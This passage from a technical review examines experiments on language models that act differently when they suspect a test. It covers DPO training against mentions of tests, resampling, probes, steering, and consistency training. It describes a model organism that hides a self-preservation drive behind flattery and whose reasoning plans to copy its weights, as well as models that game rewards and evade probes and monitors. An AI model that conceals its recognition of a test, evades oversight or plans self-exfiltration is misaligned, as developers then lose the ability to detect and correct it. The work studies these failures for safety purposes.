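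In Schoen and colleagues' experiment, removing the remarks made the model look worse in the test. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the test, a developer should want this result, because it is closer to what users will see. Training away the remarks would have the same appeal. Its purpose would be to stop the model from adjusting its conduct to the test, not to improve that conduct, so a developer should expect measured misbehaviour to rise if the training works. If the results stay as good as before, either the remarks made no difference or the model still recognises the test without them.

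The effect also depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts remarks about being tested by Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, into those about its abilities and those about its boundaries. On prompts about security and public safety, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the prompt as a test of ability. To check whether the remarks caused this difference, the researchers inserted remarks of each kind into reasoning that had none, and 10 of the 11 remarks shifted compliance as predicted. Training could therefore halve the overall rate of remarks without reducing the ones that matter for safety.

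Some models respond little to such edits. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted and removed statements of awareness in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. For those models, removing the statements would probably change behaviour little in either direction.

### Training two model organisms not to mention tests

In 2026 a group of researchers used DPO to train two model organisms not to write about whether they were being tested. Unlike editing a transcript, this changes the model's weights. The researchers then checked whether the organisms still behaved differently in tests, to learn how much that behaviour depends on writing about being tested. They did not recommend the practice for new models.

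The first organism adds type hints to Python code when it thinks it is being evaluated. Tim Hua and colleagues built it mainly by training a model on generated documents that describe this behaviour. The model also learned that a fictional company called Wood Labs evaluates models, so the company's name alone can suggest a test. The second organism, RogueQwen, has an overwhelming drive to keep itself running, which it hides behind gushing flattery whenever it suspects a test. Its makers have not published how they built it.

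The researchers built RogueQwen's training pairs from everyday requests, such as one for a sunscreen that suits oily skin, and added a system prompt announcing a capability evaluation. They kept only the model's reasoning and discarded its answers, so the training put no direct pressure on the answers. A judge then marked each sentence about being tested or deployed and decided whether the reasoning would still make sense without it. If it would, the shortened version became the better response in a pair and the original the worse one. The researchers made 527 pairs for RogueQwen and used the same procedure, with more direct announcements of an evaluation, to make 500 for Hua's organism.

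The judge marked both remarks that the interaction might be a test and remarks such as "this is probably a genuine interaction", because the researchers found the two hard to separate. The training therefore discouraged the organisms from commenting on whether they were being tested.

The researchers also dropped every example that referred to the behaviour they planned to measure. RogueQwen often mentions a test and its plan to flatter the user in the same sentence, so deleting that sentence would have trained it against flattery too. The pairs for Hua's organism contained no coding and no mention of Wood Labs, and those for RogueQwen contained no alignment audits and no questions about shutdown. With the cues, tasks and behaviour all held out, the behaviour could change only through generalisation. A developer of a real model would be relying on generalisation too, because they usually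 don't know which cues the model responds to or how those cues change its behaviour.

The researchers tested Hua's organism on 256 coding questions, with and without Wood Labs in the system prompt. They tested RogueQwen on 600 questions, each asked once plainly and once as part of an announced alignment audit. Some questions were about its imminent shutdown or replacement, some were about lasting constraints such as having its memory wiped, and the rest were about mundane work. Only the mundane questions asked plainly counted as deployment-like. The table gives the results after one epoch of training (one pass through the pairs) for Hua's organism and two epochs for RogueQwen.

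| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Hua's organism** | | |
| States awareness, test-like prompts | 22% | about 0% |
| Type hints, test-like prompts | 14% | 3% |
| Type hints, deployment-like prompts | 6% | 1% |
| **RogueQwen** | | |
| States awareness, test-like prompts | 99% | 67% |
| Sycophancy, test-like prompts | 86–89% | 86–89% |
| Sycophancy, deployment-like prompts | 10% | 29% |
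| Reasoning states misaligned intent, test-like prompts | 8% | 25% |

In Hua's model organism, type hints under test cues became rarer along with the statements of evaluation awareness. Their rate fell below the 6% seen without test cues before training, and the researchers conclude that the gaming practically disappeared. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds, because the original gap was only eight percentage points. Type hints also became rarer on deployment-like prompts, so the organism may partly have lost the habit of writing them. It still used them about three times as often when Wood Labs was mentioned, but the rates were so low that the ratio means little.

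After training, RogueQwen wrote less about tests, but under test it flattered the user and accepted being shut down as much as before. The gap between its behaviour on test prompts and on deployment-like prompts narrowed by about 19 points, only because it became more sycophantic on the deployment-like ones. A developer who looked only at the gap would have counted this as progress.

In one of the shutdown questions, for example, a user tells RogueQwen that all temporary containers will stop tonight and asks whether to save anything. Before training, the model's reasoning includes the question of whether this is an evaluation, and its answer praises the user with delight. After two epochs, the reasoning treats the shutdown as real and includes a plan to copy the model's weights somewhere safe, but the answer still offers delighted praise, along with an assurance that the model is perfectly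 content.

At first, RogueQwen's answers were sycophantic 19% of the time when its reasoning treated a test-like prompt as real. This rose to 43% after one epoch and 69% after two. When the reasoning treated the prompt as a test, the rate stayed near 100%. The number of responses that treated the prompt as real also grew, from 145 to 360. If 19% of the 145 and 69% of the 360 were sycophantic, the second group had about 215 more responses and about 220 more sycophantic ones. The responses are not matched one to one, but training seems to have mostly changed how the reasoning described the situation rather than the answers.

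The rise in stated misaligned intent is harder to judge. The training pairs neither favored nor penalized such statements, so they were effectively a held-out signal. After training, a developer who searched the reasoning for plans to escape or sabotage would have found more of them, and learned something about RogueQwen's goals in situations it treats as unobserved. But the reasoning also became a worse guide to the answer that followed it.

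### Why the two organisms differed

The researchers attribute the difference to RogueQwen's earlier training. Its makers had removed the reasoning from half of its examples of evaluation awareness, so that it would learn to flatter evaluators even when it could not reason first. According to the researchers, the model therefore learned to respond to the cues of a test by reflex, and training on its reasoning cannot change a response that doesn't depend on that reasoning.

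Two observations from before the DPO training support this explanation. With reasoning switched off, RogueQwen remained sycophantic in about 100% of its answers under test, whereas Hua's organism used type hints no more often under test than in deployment. Even when its reasoning had concluded that the situation was real, RogueQwen was sycophantic in 19% of its answers under test cues, compared with 9% on deployment-like prompts. So the cues had some effect on its answers beyond that of its stated conclusion.

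Hua's organism does not depend entirely on written reasoning either. With reasoning off, it still used type hints 15% of the time when the researchers told it explicitly that it was being evaluated, compared with 6% in deployment. In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua (2025) found the same tendency in an earlier version of the organism. They had to discard 17% of the responses that were supposed to contain no reasoning, because the model had reasoned anyway, but the rest still contained more type hints when the prompts suggested an evaluation.

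The explanation remains a conjecture because there are only two organisms. They differ in their base model, their behavior under test and what triggers that behavior, so any of these could be responsible. RogueQwen's reflex was also built in deliberately, and nobody knows whether a production model that learned to game tests by itself would have one. The clean result in Hua's organism could be just as artificial.

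The training also damaged both models. Hua's organism failed to finish about 17% of its responses within the length limit, up from 3%. RogueQwen's share of unfinished responses rose from 0.2% to 12.2% after two epochs and 58.7% after five. The researchers excluded unfinished responses from all their rates and drew no conclusions from the five-epoch version. Training RogueQwen harder to remove its remaining statements of evaluation awareness would therefore have broken the model before eliminating them.

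RogueQwen also recognizes tests in an oddly narrow range of situations. Under the system prompt that announced a capability evaluation, its reasoning concluded that it was being evaluated only about 1% of the time, so many of the remarks in its training pairs must have raised the possibility of a test and then dismissed it. The statements that survived training were concentrated where the cues were strongest. After two epochs, the reasoning still treated 89% of shutdown and constraint questions as tests when they came with an audit announcement, but only 18% without one. The training may have reduced speculation about tests in ordinary requests more than it reduced recognition of an obvious audit. This cannot fully explain the sycophancy, which remained common even where the reasoning treated the situation as real.

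### Removing the statements without training

Training can change what a model recognises as well as what it writes, so it is hard to tell how much the written statements themselves affected its behaviour. Resampling avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher has the model regenerate its reasoning until a version contains no statement of evaluation awareness, then examines the answer that follows.

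Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did this with two organisms that use type hints more often in evaluations. Resampling removed every statement of awareness that they could detect. In an organism based on Nemotron, the same model family as Hua's organism, a 7.0% gap in type-hint use remained between test-like and deployment-like prompts. In a smaller organism based on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

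A team at UK AISI obtained a similar result with a simpler version of Hua's organism. With reasoning on, it used type hints about 70% of the time when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was deployed. Nearly all of the extra type hints came in responses that stated awareness of the evaluation, so the organism seemed very open about what it was doing. The team then resampled those responses until the statements disappeared. Type hints still appeared about half the time, whereas they should have fallen to around 10% if the behaviour had depended on the statements.

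This would put the overall rate near 40%, higher than the 25% that the UK AISI team measured when it told the model not to reason at all, so reasoning that never mentions a test must also contribute to the rate. The team suggests that a model may recognise a test and respond by thinking about "professional coding standards", which leads it to add type hints without mentioning evaluation. A judge looking for statements of awareness would not flag such reasoning, so a penalty based on that judge would not apply to it. The experiment was short, and its results changed a good deal with the wording of the prompts.

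Resampling left a 7-point gap, while DPO reduced the gap to 2 points, though in a different Nemotron organism. One possible reason is that resampling selects transcripts that don't mention the test from a model that still recognises it, whereas DPO made Hua's organism less likely to consider whether it was being tested. If so, training on the reasoning can sometimes reduce the recognition itself, which would be a point in favour of such training.

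Donnelly and colleagues show that training can also produce the opposite combination. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, their base model remarked in 34.5% of its responses that the prompt was a test question. After training to keep such remarks out of its reasoning, the model made them in 17.0% of responses but printed §, its sign for a recognised evaluation, in 99.7%. This shows that a model can recognise a test and act on it while saying little about it in its reasoning. But the training pairs also rewarded the model for printing the sign on test prompts and omitting it elsewhere, so we can't conclude that a model would end up this way if its developer trained only on the reasoning.

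### What a clean transcript proves

After two epochs, 33% of RogueQwen's responses to test-like prompts were clean, meaning they contained no statement of evaluation awareness. About 23% of all its responses to these prompts were both clean and sycophantic. So roughly 70% of the clean responses were sycophantic, which is how RogueQwen behaves when it suspects a test. In Hua's model organism, nearly every transcript was clean, and only 3% of answers under test contained type hints. A developer with only the transcripts could not tell which kind of model had written a clean one.

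After developers train a model not to say that it suspects a test, a transcript without such statements shows only that the training changed what the model writes. A statement that still appears after the training is good evidence that the model suspects a test, since the model wrote it despite pressure not to. The same caution applies when developers discourage these statements unintentionally, whether through bias-augmented consistency training or by accidentally grading the reasoning.

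In production models too, behaviour under test may not show why written metagaming has declined, as OpenAI found with o3. One of its evaluations gives the model a reason to falsify a log of values that exceed a limit. Between a late stage of capabilities training and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write its metagaming down, and that the company is still working on a way to tell which.

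Even without any training on the reasoning, a single transcript that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test. Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, used the next-word probabilities of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to measure how likely it was to write "The user might be testing" at each point in its reasoning. On a set of safety prompts, whether a response went on to state awareness explained only 0.4% of the variation in this measure, while whether the prompt ever led to such a statement in 100 attempts explained 24.9%. The suspicion depended mostly on the prompt, and whether a given response expressed it was largely chance.

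Aranguri's measure can therefore find suspicion in responses that don't mention it. A single measurement distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for counting statements of awareness across 100 responses. But it would be a poor held-out signal after DPO on the reasoning, because DPO lowers the probability of the sentences that this method measures. He also cites his earlier work with Joseph Bloom, which found that stating awareness makes Kimi K2.5 more likely to refuse these prompts. Two responses may therefore reflect the same suspicion but end differently if only one states it.

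Probes depend less directly on the text, and Montoya and colleagues found that theirs still worked after the statements were removed. They trained the probes on prompts unrelated to coding and applied them to the resampled coding responses, where the AUROC was 0.81 for the Nemotron organism and 0.71 for the Qwen3.5 one. But resampling doesn't change the weights, so this result provides little evidence about whether probes still work after training.

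The developer can learn more by running tests before training on the reasoning begins. Switching the reasoning off and measuring the gap again would have distinguished RogueQwen from Hua's organism at the start, by showing that RogueQwen's behaviour did not depend on the written reasoning. This test works only if the developer already knows which behaviour to measure. OpenAI is using the statements that current models still make to check other detection methods.

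A method that passes such a check may still fail on a model that has learned not to state its awareness. Donnelly and colleagues trained six of their ten probes on the base model's stated awareness, then applied them to the model organism they had trained to suppress it. The best of the six predicted the § sign fairly well on real user conversations, with an AUROC of 0.794. On prompts written to raise suspicion of a test, its AUROC was 0.527, no better than chance.

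## Experiments that train on or alter internal representations

A developer who can no longer trust the model's written reasoning can instead use its activations in three ways. They can include a probe's score in the reward or the loss, so that training lowers the score. They can train the model so that its activations on a prompt containing some cue match its activations on the same prompt without the cue. Or they can steer the model during a test by adding a vector to its activations.

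Training on a probe score or towards target activations optimises against the signal. Both methods favour any weight change that shrinks the internal difference, whether or not the model still acts differently. Steering during a test leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model no feedback about whether the vector worked, so the model can't learn to get round it. Once the developer removes the vector, the model's activations are as informative as before. This would not be true of steering during training, because the weights would adapt to the vector.

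### Training on a probe score

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model directly against an evaluation-awareness probe, so the nearest evidence comes from other behaviours. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, studied reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the developer did not intend. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on programming exercises. The reward depended on one test that the model could see, so the model could earn it without solving the problem. An output counted as hacking if it passed the visible test but failed at least one test hidden from the model.

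The researchers built a probe to tell hacking from honest solutions, using outputs from an earlier run without a monitor. On 256 of these outputs it reached an AUROC of 0.775, which was good enough to pass their check. They then froze the probe and added its score *q*, which runs from 0 to 1, to both the loss and the reward:

loss = usual loss + q

reward = usual reward − q

In all three training runs, *q* stayed at about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step to the last, yet 95% to 97% of the final outputs involved hacking, almost as many as the 98% in a run without a monitor. A developer watching only *q* would have thought the training had completely succeeded.

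Training did not cause this apparent concealment, because the score was already at its floor at the first recorded step. Zhou and Tao found that the training software had read the probe in the wrong place. They had checked the probe on activations at the end of the model's code. During training, the software first added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, with the answer "Yes", and read the activations after that. At this position the probe gave nearly the same score to everything.

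A score that low also gives the model almost nothing to learn from. The probe is a logistic regression, so its score q changes with its input at a rate of q(1 − q), which is also about 10⁻⁹ here. The extra term in the loss therefore had almost no effect on the weights, and subtracting a billionth from the reward made no difference. In effect, these were three more runs without a monitor. They show that a probe can pass its check and still give invalid scores during training, but they don't show whether a model would learn to evade a working probe.

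The accuracy of evaluation-awareness probes also depends on where in the text they read activations. On real user conversations, the AUROC of Donnelly and colleagues' best probe fell from 0.794 just before the reasoning to 0.640 at the start of the reasoning. In a Nemotron model that Heidari and colleagues studied, activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt were uninformative in all but the earliest layers, but averages over the whole prompt separated tests from real messages in the middle layers. A developer would need to check a probe inside the training software, on examples with known answers, before relying on it.

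### The same reading with different behaviour

Zhou and Tao also trained against two monitors that did not use a probe. Both measure how early in its reasoning the model settles on its eventual answer. Settling early is suspicious in these exercises because the dominant exploit is available immediately. One monitor measures this at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single early point. Both monitors had passed the same check as the probe, with AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.732.

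| Monitor used in training | Its reading after training | Hacking, by run | Passed all tests, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | – | 98% | 0% |
| Probe | about 10⁻⁹ | 95%, 97%, 96% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Early commitment, five points | median 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% | 42%, 1%, 3% |
| Early commitment, one point | median 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% | 1%, 31%, 34% |

The runs for each monitor differed only in their random seeds. Every run against an early-commitment monitor ended with a median score of zero, yet the share of hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. The average scores didn't identify the runs with more hacking either. With the single-point monitor, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

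Only the hidden tests distinguished the outcomes. The probe would not have done so even if the researchers had applied it in the right place. When they applied it there after training, its average score was 0.25 for a run with 88% hacking and 0.54 for a run with 16%.

Between 42% and 56% of outputs from the runs with less hacking failed even the visible test, so those runs were not clear successes. Most of the failures the researchers reviewed were genuine but flawed attempts. Three runs per monitor can show that both outcomes happen, but not how often. The setup also made a zero reading easy to reach, because the penalty compared each answer with other answers to the same exercise instead of an absolute standard.

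### What this implies for evaluation-awareness probes

Training against a working probe can produce either an honest model or one that evades the probe. Zhou and Tao cite *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments produced both. The outcome depended on the strength of the detector, the size of the penalty and how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. Training produced honest models when the penalty and this constraint were both strong enough. Zhou and Tao used a weak constraint, under which hacking and evasion are common. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Gupta and Jenner and by McGuinness and colleagues, in which models could evade probes while keeping the targeted behaviour, and could also evade probes not used in training.

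These results make it unsafe to assume that a lower evaluation-awareness score means less awareness, but they don't show that the training must fail. The results from Gupta and Jenner and from McGuinness are especially relevant to the plan of training against one probe and keeping another for evaluation. If evasion carries over to unseen probes, the second probe may fail along with the first.

Current evaluation-awareness probes are also a poor starting point for such training, since even the best one Donnelly and colleagues tested had a lower median AUROC than Zhou and Tao's probe. They also tested two newer methods for reading activations. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words a set of activations makes more likely, and its best version reached a median of 0.717. An Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. Neither did clearly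 better than chance on prompts written to raise suspicion of a test, so a developer could not simply switch to one of them for an independent check.

Probes also differ in which tests they recognise. Devbunova ran her standard and improved probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety tests, and neither probe labelled any request as a test. Nguyen and colleagues, using a different model and different probes, found that theirs did recognise current safety evaluations. Training against a probe like Devbunova's might change how the model represents exam questions without changing how it reacts to safety tests.

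Zhou and Tao could run the hidden tests, but a developer who trains against an evaluation-awareness probe has no direct equivalent before release. The closest substitute is a set of deployment-like prompts, which the model may recognise as an evaluation.

A probe that isn't used in training seems to survive ordinary training fairly well. Heidari and colleagues built the same probe at successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The first stage of fine-tuning changed the direction considerably, but DPO and reasoning training hardly changed it further. The directions after these three stages had similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger one with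 the direction in the base model, before any fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence about training that targets evaluation awareness, but they suggest that developers need not expect every round of training to ruin a probe.

### Using activations as a training target

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which does not require a probe. ACT uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue, such as a user's remark that they prefer a wrong answer. The model learns to process the prompt with the cue as it processed the prompt without the cue before this training.

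The researchers first tested the idea without training, by copying activations. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean question and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on the same question with a misleading suggestion added and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so they decided to train all layers together.

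ACT trains the model to produce those activations by itself. For each pair, it adds to the loss

average over layers and positions of ‖a(cued prompt) − a₀(clean prompt)‖²

where *a* is the activations of the model in training and a₀ those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, after the last difference between them. When the researchers tried to match every position, the model's behaviour became erratic. They also multiplied this term by 0.0001, because even small pressure on activations can change behaviour a great deal. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same factor in its own version of ACT, where activations can reach sizes of 100 to more than 300 and their squares would otherwise overwhelm the calculation.

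Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, which uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as the training target instead of its activations on that prompt. They tested both methods on misleading suggestions from users, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, which a model should answer. The table gives results for their largest Gemma 3 model and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Before training | After ACT | After BCT |
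|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | |
| Resists a wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Resists a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT and ACT worked about equally well against misleading suggestions. BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to work much better than BCT, since it acts more directly on the model's processing, but neither was true. Using both methods at once gave about the same results as BCT alone, possibly because BCT had a much larger effect on the weights than ACT did.

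The methods also changed the models in different ways. The researchers tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to resist misleading suggestions. ACT brought the activations on the two prompts closer together, as intended, but barely reduced BCT's loss. BCT made the model's behaviour more consistent but moved the activations further apart.

For a developer who wants to keep a probe as a held-out signal, this is a point in favour of BCT. If a model can behave alike on two prompts while its activations still differ, a probe may still be able to tell that it recognises the test. ACT works directly against this. For a probe with a direction *v* of length one,

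|a(test) · v − a(real) · v| ≤ ‖a(test) − a(real)‖

so the gap between the two scores can't be larger than the distance that ACT reduces. If the distance reached zero, no probe reading those positions could separate the prompts, including probes that nobody has built yet. The model might still recognise the test, because ACT puts no pressure on the activations at the cue itself, and the model can look back at the cue when it writes its answer.

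Irpan and colleagues did not test any of this on evaluation awareness. Greater distance overall also does not guarantee that a particular probe still works. They switched off Gemini's reasoning, so the Gemini results don't show how ACT would affect what a model writes about being tested.

To apply ACT to evaluation gaming, a developer must also choose which prompt provides the target activations. The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only examples where the original behaviour was good. The hypothetical model introduced at the start misbehaves on 10% of test-like prompts and 40% of deployment-like ones. If the developer used the deployment-like activations as the target, the model might learn to misbehave as often in tests as it does in deployment. If they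 used the test-like activations, it might behave better with real users, but perhaps only because it now processed every conversation as a test. The probe would then give similar scores to both kinds of prompt, so the developer could no longer use it to find out what the model recognises.

### Steering a model during a test

Steering can help measure a gap without training on it. Hua, Qin, Marks and colleagues (2026) built the type-hint organism for this purpose in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 116 million tokens of generated documents (synthetic document fine-tuning). The documents presented the model's type-hint habit, the role of Wood Labs and a habit of using emoji with real users as separate facts, so the model had to connect the first two to react to the company's name. The researchers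 then strengthened the type-hint habit in four rounds. They posed coding questions in an evaluation setting, collected answers that contained type hints, and trained the model on them.

The steering vector came from the sixteen pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues later reused for their probe. Hua and colleagues computed it from the original Nemotron model, before any training on type hints, so it could not simply encode the habit they had added. In Heidari and colleagues' version of the method, steering replaces the activations *a* at a chosen layer with

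a + α × m × v

where *v* is the direction from "evaluator" to "real user", *m* is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards deployment and a negative one towards evaluation.

Steering the model organism towards deployment made it use fewer type hints in evaluations, closer to its behaviour when deployed. The researchers had decided in advance how the deployed organism should behave, so they could tell that the steering vector had moved it in the right direction. The vector also changed how often an earlier version of the organism used type hints with its reasoning switched off, so steering does not work only by changing what the model writes about tests.

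Donnelly and colleagues later used vectors built from the same pairs to steer six layers at once in their own model organism, which prints § when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. The table shows the share of answers containing §.

| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
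| Questions that invite common errors (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 100% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The vector nearly eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but most answers to obvious exam questions still contained it. So if a developer steers a model towards believing it is deployed and its behaviour stays the same, the model may not have been gaming the test, or the vector may have been too weak to overcome the cues. Telling this organism that it was not being evaluated worked much better, probably because its training explicitly tied the sign to evaluation. Production models don't reliably believe such statements.

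The same direction predicted where the sign would appear no better than chance. A vector that works for changing a behaviour can therefore be useless for detecting it, so a developer has to test it separately for each purpose.

Steering often has to be strong to work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports results from probes on 35 open-weight models, which typically separated tests from deployment best at a layer just before the middle of the model. One model with only a billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.86. But changing behaviour took strong steering across many layers. Steering too strongly causes other problems. Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B at some layers and steering strengths.

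Steering alone may not work on smaller models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) covers models under 14 billion parameters and reports that steering fails in the smaller ones, while rewriting prompts to remove signs of a test becomes less effective in the larger ones. Combining the two methods changed the models' behaviour in 70.58% of cases on average.

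There is also some evidence for sandbagging, a kind of gaming that matters more than type hints. Nguyen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler parts, to find features related to evaluation. Steering Llama 3.3 with these features partially uncovered sandbagging.

### What a steering vector changes

For steering to restore deployment behaviour, the vector should change whether the model thinks it is in a test and little else. Heidari and colleagues measured how steering affected what four models wrote, using a judge to score stated awareness from 0 to 3. Steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo 3 and 0.2 in the larger one, but the results for Qwen3-32B were erratic. Steering towards deployment didn't consistently lower the score, but it was close to zero to begin with.

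The direction affects statements of awareness even though, prompt by prompt, the probe's scores barely correlate with them. The two do rise together over training in Olmo 3, where the first stage of fine-tuning improved the probe's accuracy and increased stated awareness, from 0.5% to 3.7% of responses in the smaller model. But stated awareness was rare in every model, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict. Steering may also push the activations well beyond the range that ordinary prompts produce. The weak correlation is therefore compatible with a causal link, but it still means neither signal can substitute for the other.

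*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates a model's recognition of its situation from its selection of an action, which a single vector can mix together. In a model trained to behave differently in evaluations, the researchers built context probes to detect the recognition and behaviour probes to detect the selected action. A context direction increased the model's test-like behaviour, so recognition itself can drive that behaviour.

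The distinction would also matter in training. A penalty on a behaviour probe might suppress one response to tests while the model still recognised them and responded in other ways. A penalty on a context probe targets recognition, but if the model hid that recognition instead of losing it, the developer would lose a way to detect every kind of gaming that depends on it. If a vector or probe mixed recognition and response, the developer wouldn't know which they had changed.

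Evaluation awareness comes in more than one kind, and *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* criticises steering that simply tries to suppress it. Qwen3-32B's compliance differed between supposed tests of its abilities and supposed tests of its boundaries, and this gap remained in every steering condition the researchers tried. Lower overall awareness could therefore accompany either higher or lower compliance, depending on which kind of awareness the steering vector reduced.

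In a production model, nobody knows the correct deployment behaviour in advance, so a steering vector's side effects are hard to tell from a successful correction. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tests nine ways of building a steering vector for Kimi K2.5, four of them copied from published tests of Claude models. Of those four, only a contrast between fiction and reality worked on Kimi, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. If a developer steered with that vector and saw more harm, the model might have been hiding harmful behaviour during tests, or the vector might have caused it. A new vector, based on nudging the model to consider whether it was being evaluated, could raise or lower awareness and reduced harmful behaviour at every strength.

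Because different vectors can give such different results, a developer could also fool themselves without training anything. If they tried all nine and kept the one that made the model look safest, they would be selecting for a reassuring result, just as if they had restarted training until a model passed. Donnelly and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing layers and strengths on one set of general questions and a held-out set of user conversations before measuring the effect on the rest of their prompts.

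## Experiments that train on the difference in behaviour

A developer can also train only on the model's behaviour, without using its reasoning or activations. If a model misbehaves on 10% of test-like prompts and 40% of deployment-like ones, training can aim to make the two rates equal. Consistency training works roughly this way, although most experiments have used it to reduce sycophancy (a model's tendency to defer to its users) rather than evaluation gaming. Versions of the method differ in how much of a response must stay the same when a cue appears, which affects how informative the chain of thought is after training.

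### Why copying a response discourages mentioning the cue

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has a model copy, on a cued prompt *x*, the response *y* that it gave to the clean version. It does this by minimising

−log P(y | x)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so this loss covers every word of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Suppose the cue is a remark that the user leans towards answer B, and the model would begin its reasoning with "The user seems to favour B, but I should check". The response it is trained to copy has no such sentence, because the clean prompt had no cue to comment on. Training therefore makes the sentence less likely, even though the model was about to resist the cue, which is what the developer wants.

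The model can lower its loss by becoming less influenced by the hint, by mentioning it less, or both. The loss doesn't tie these changes together, so a model could learn not to mention a hint that still affects its answer. Imran and colleagues make the same criticism of activation consistency training, which copies activations instead of words. If the hint is a sign that the prompt is a test, the sentence the model learns to omit is the one a developer would search for to find evaluation awareness.

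### Matching a rate instead of a response

The alternative that Imran and colleagues propose, rate matching, compares how often the model does something with and without the cue. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the cued prompt and 128 to the clean one. A classifier gives a response a mark *T* of 1 if its final answer is the one the cue suggests, and 0 otherwise. The average mark on the cued prompt is *p*, and the average on the clean prompt is the reference rate, p_ref. Each response to the cued prompt then earns the reward introduced earlier:

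−(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Suppose the model gives only 20 responses per prompt, and chooses B in 8 responses to the cued prompt but in only 1 response to the clean prompt. Then p is 0.40 and p_ref is 0.05. Each cued response that chose B gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and each of the other 12 gets 0.35 × 0.40 = +0.14. The update makes the 8 responses less likely and the 12 more likely, while a separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original version.

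The model then writes new responses. If 4 of 20 choose B on the cued prompt and the reference rate hasn't changed, the rewards shrink to −0.12 and +0.03. If the rate on the cued prompt fell below the reference rate, the signs would reverse and training would push it back up.

The reward does not depend on the reasoning. Suppose that 6 of the 8 responses that chose B mention the user's hint, and so do 9 of the other 12. The responses that mention it earn 6 × (−0.21) + 9 × 0.14 = 0 in total, so training neither encourages nor discourages mentioning it. The total is zero because mentions are equally common in both groups, at 75%. If responses that chose B mentioned the hint more often than the rest, the responses that mention it would earn a negative reward on average, and training would make mentions rarer.

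### How rate matching compared with BCT

Imran and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The only cue in training was a short argument for a wrong answer, which the user presented as somebody else's. They then tested the models on much harder questions with this cue and five others. One of the new cues put an irrelevant fact about a wrong option before the question. Another put a black square next to the right answer in a series of examples and next to a wrong one in the real question.

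To measure sycophancy, the researchers counted how often adding a cue switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. They also counted how often the response mentioned the cue in those cases. A fall in the rate of mentions suggests obfuscation, because the cue seems to have changed the answer in all these cases but fewer of the responses mention it.

| | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
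| Follows the trained cue | Less in both models | Less in both, by a smaller amount |
| Follows the held-out cues, on average | Less in Llama, no clear change in GPT-OSS | Less in both |
| Mentions the trained cue when it changed the answer | Much less in both | Less in GPT-OSS, no clear change in Llama |
| Mentions held-out cues when they changed the answer, on average | Much less in both | More in GPT-OSS, no clear change in Llama |
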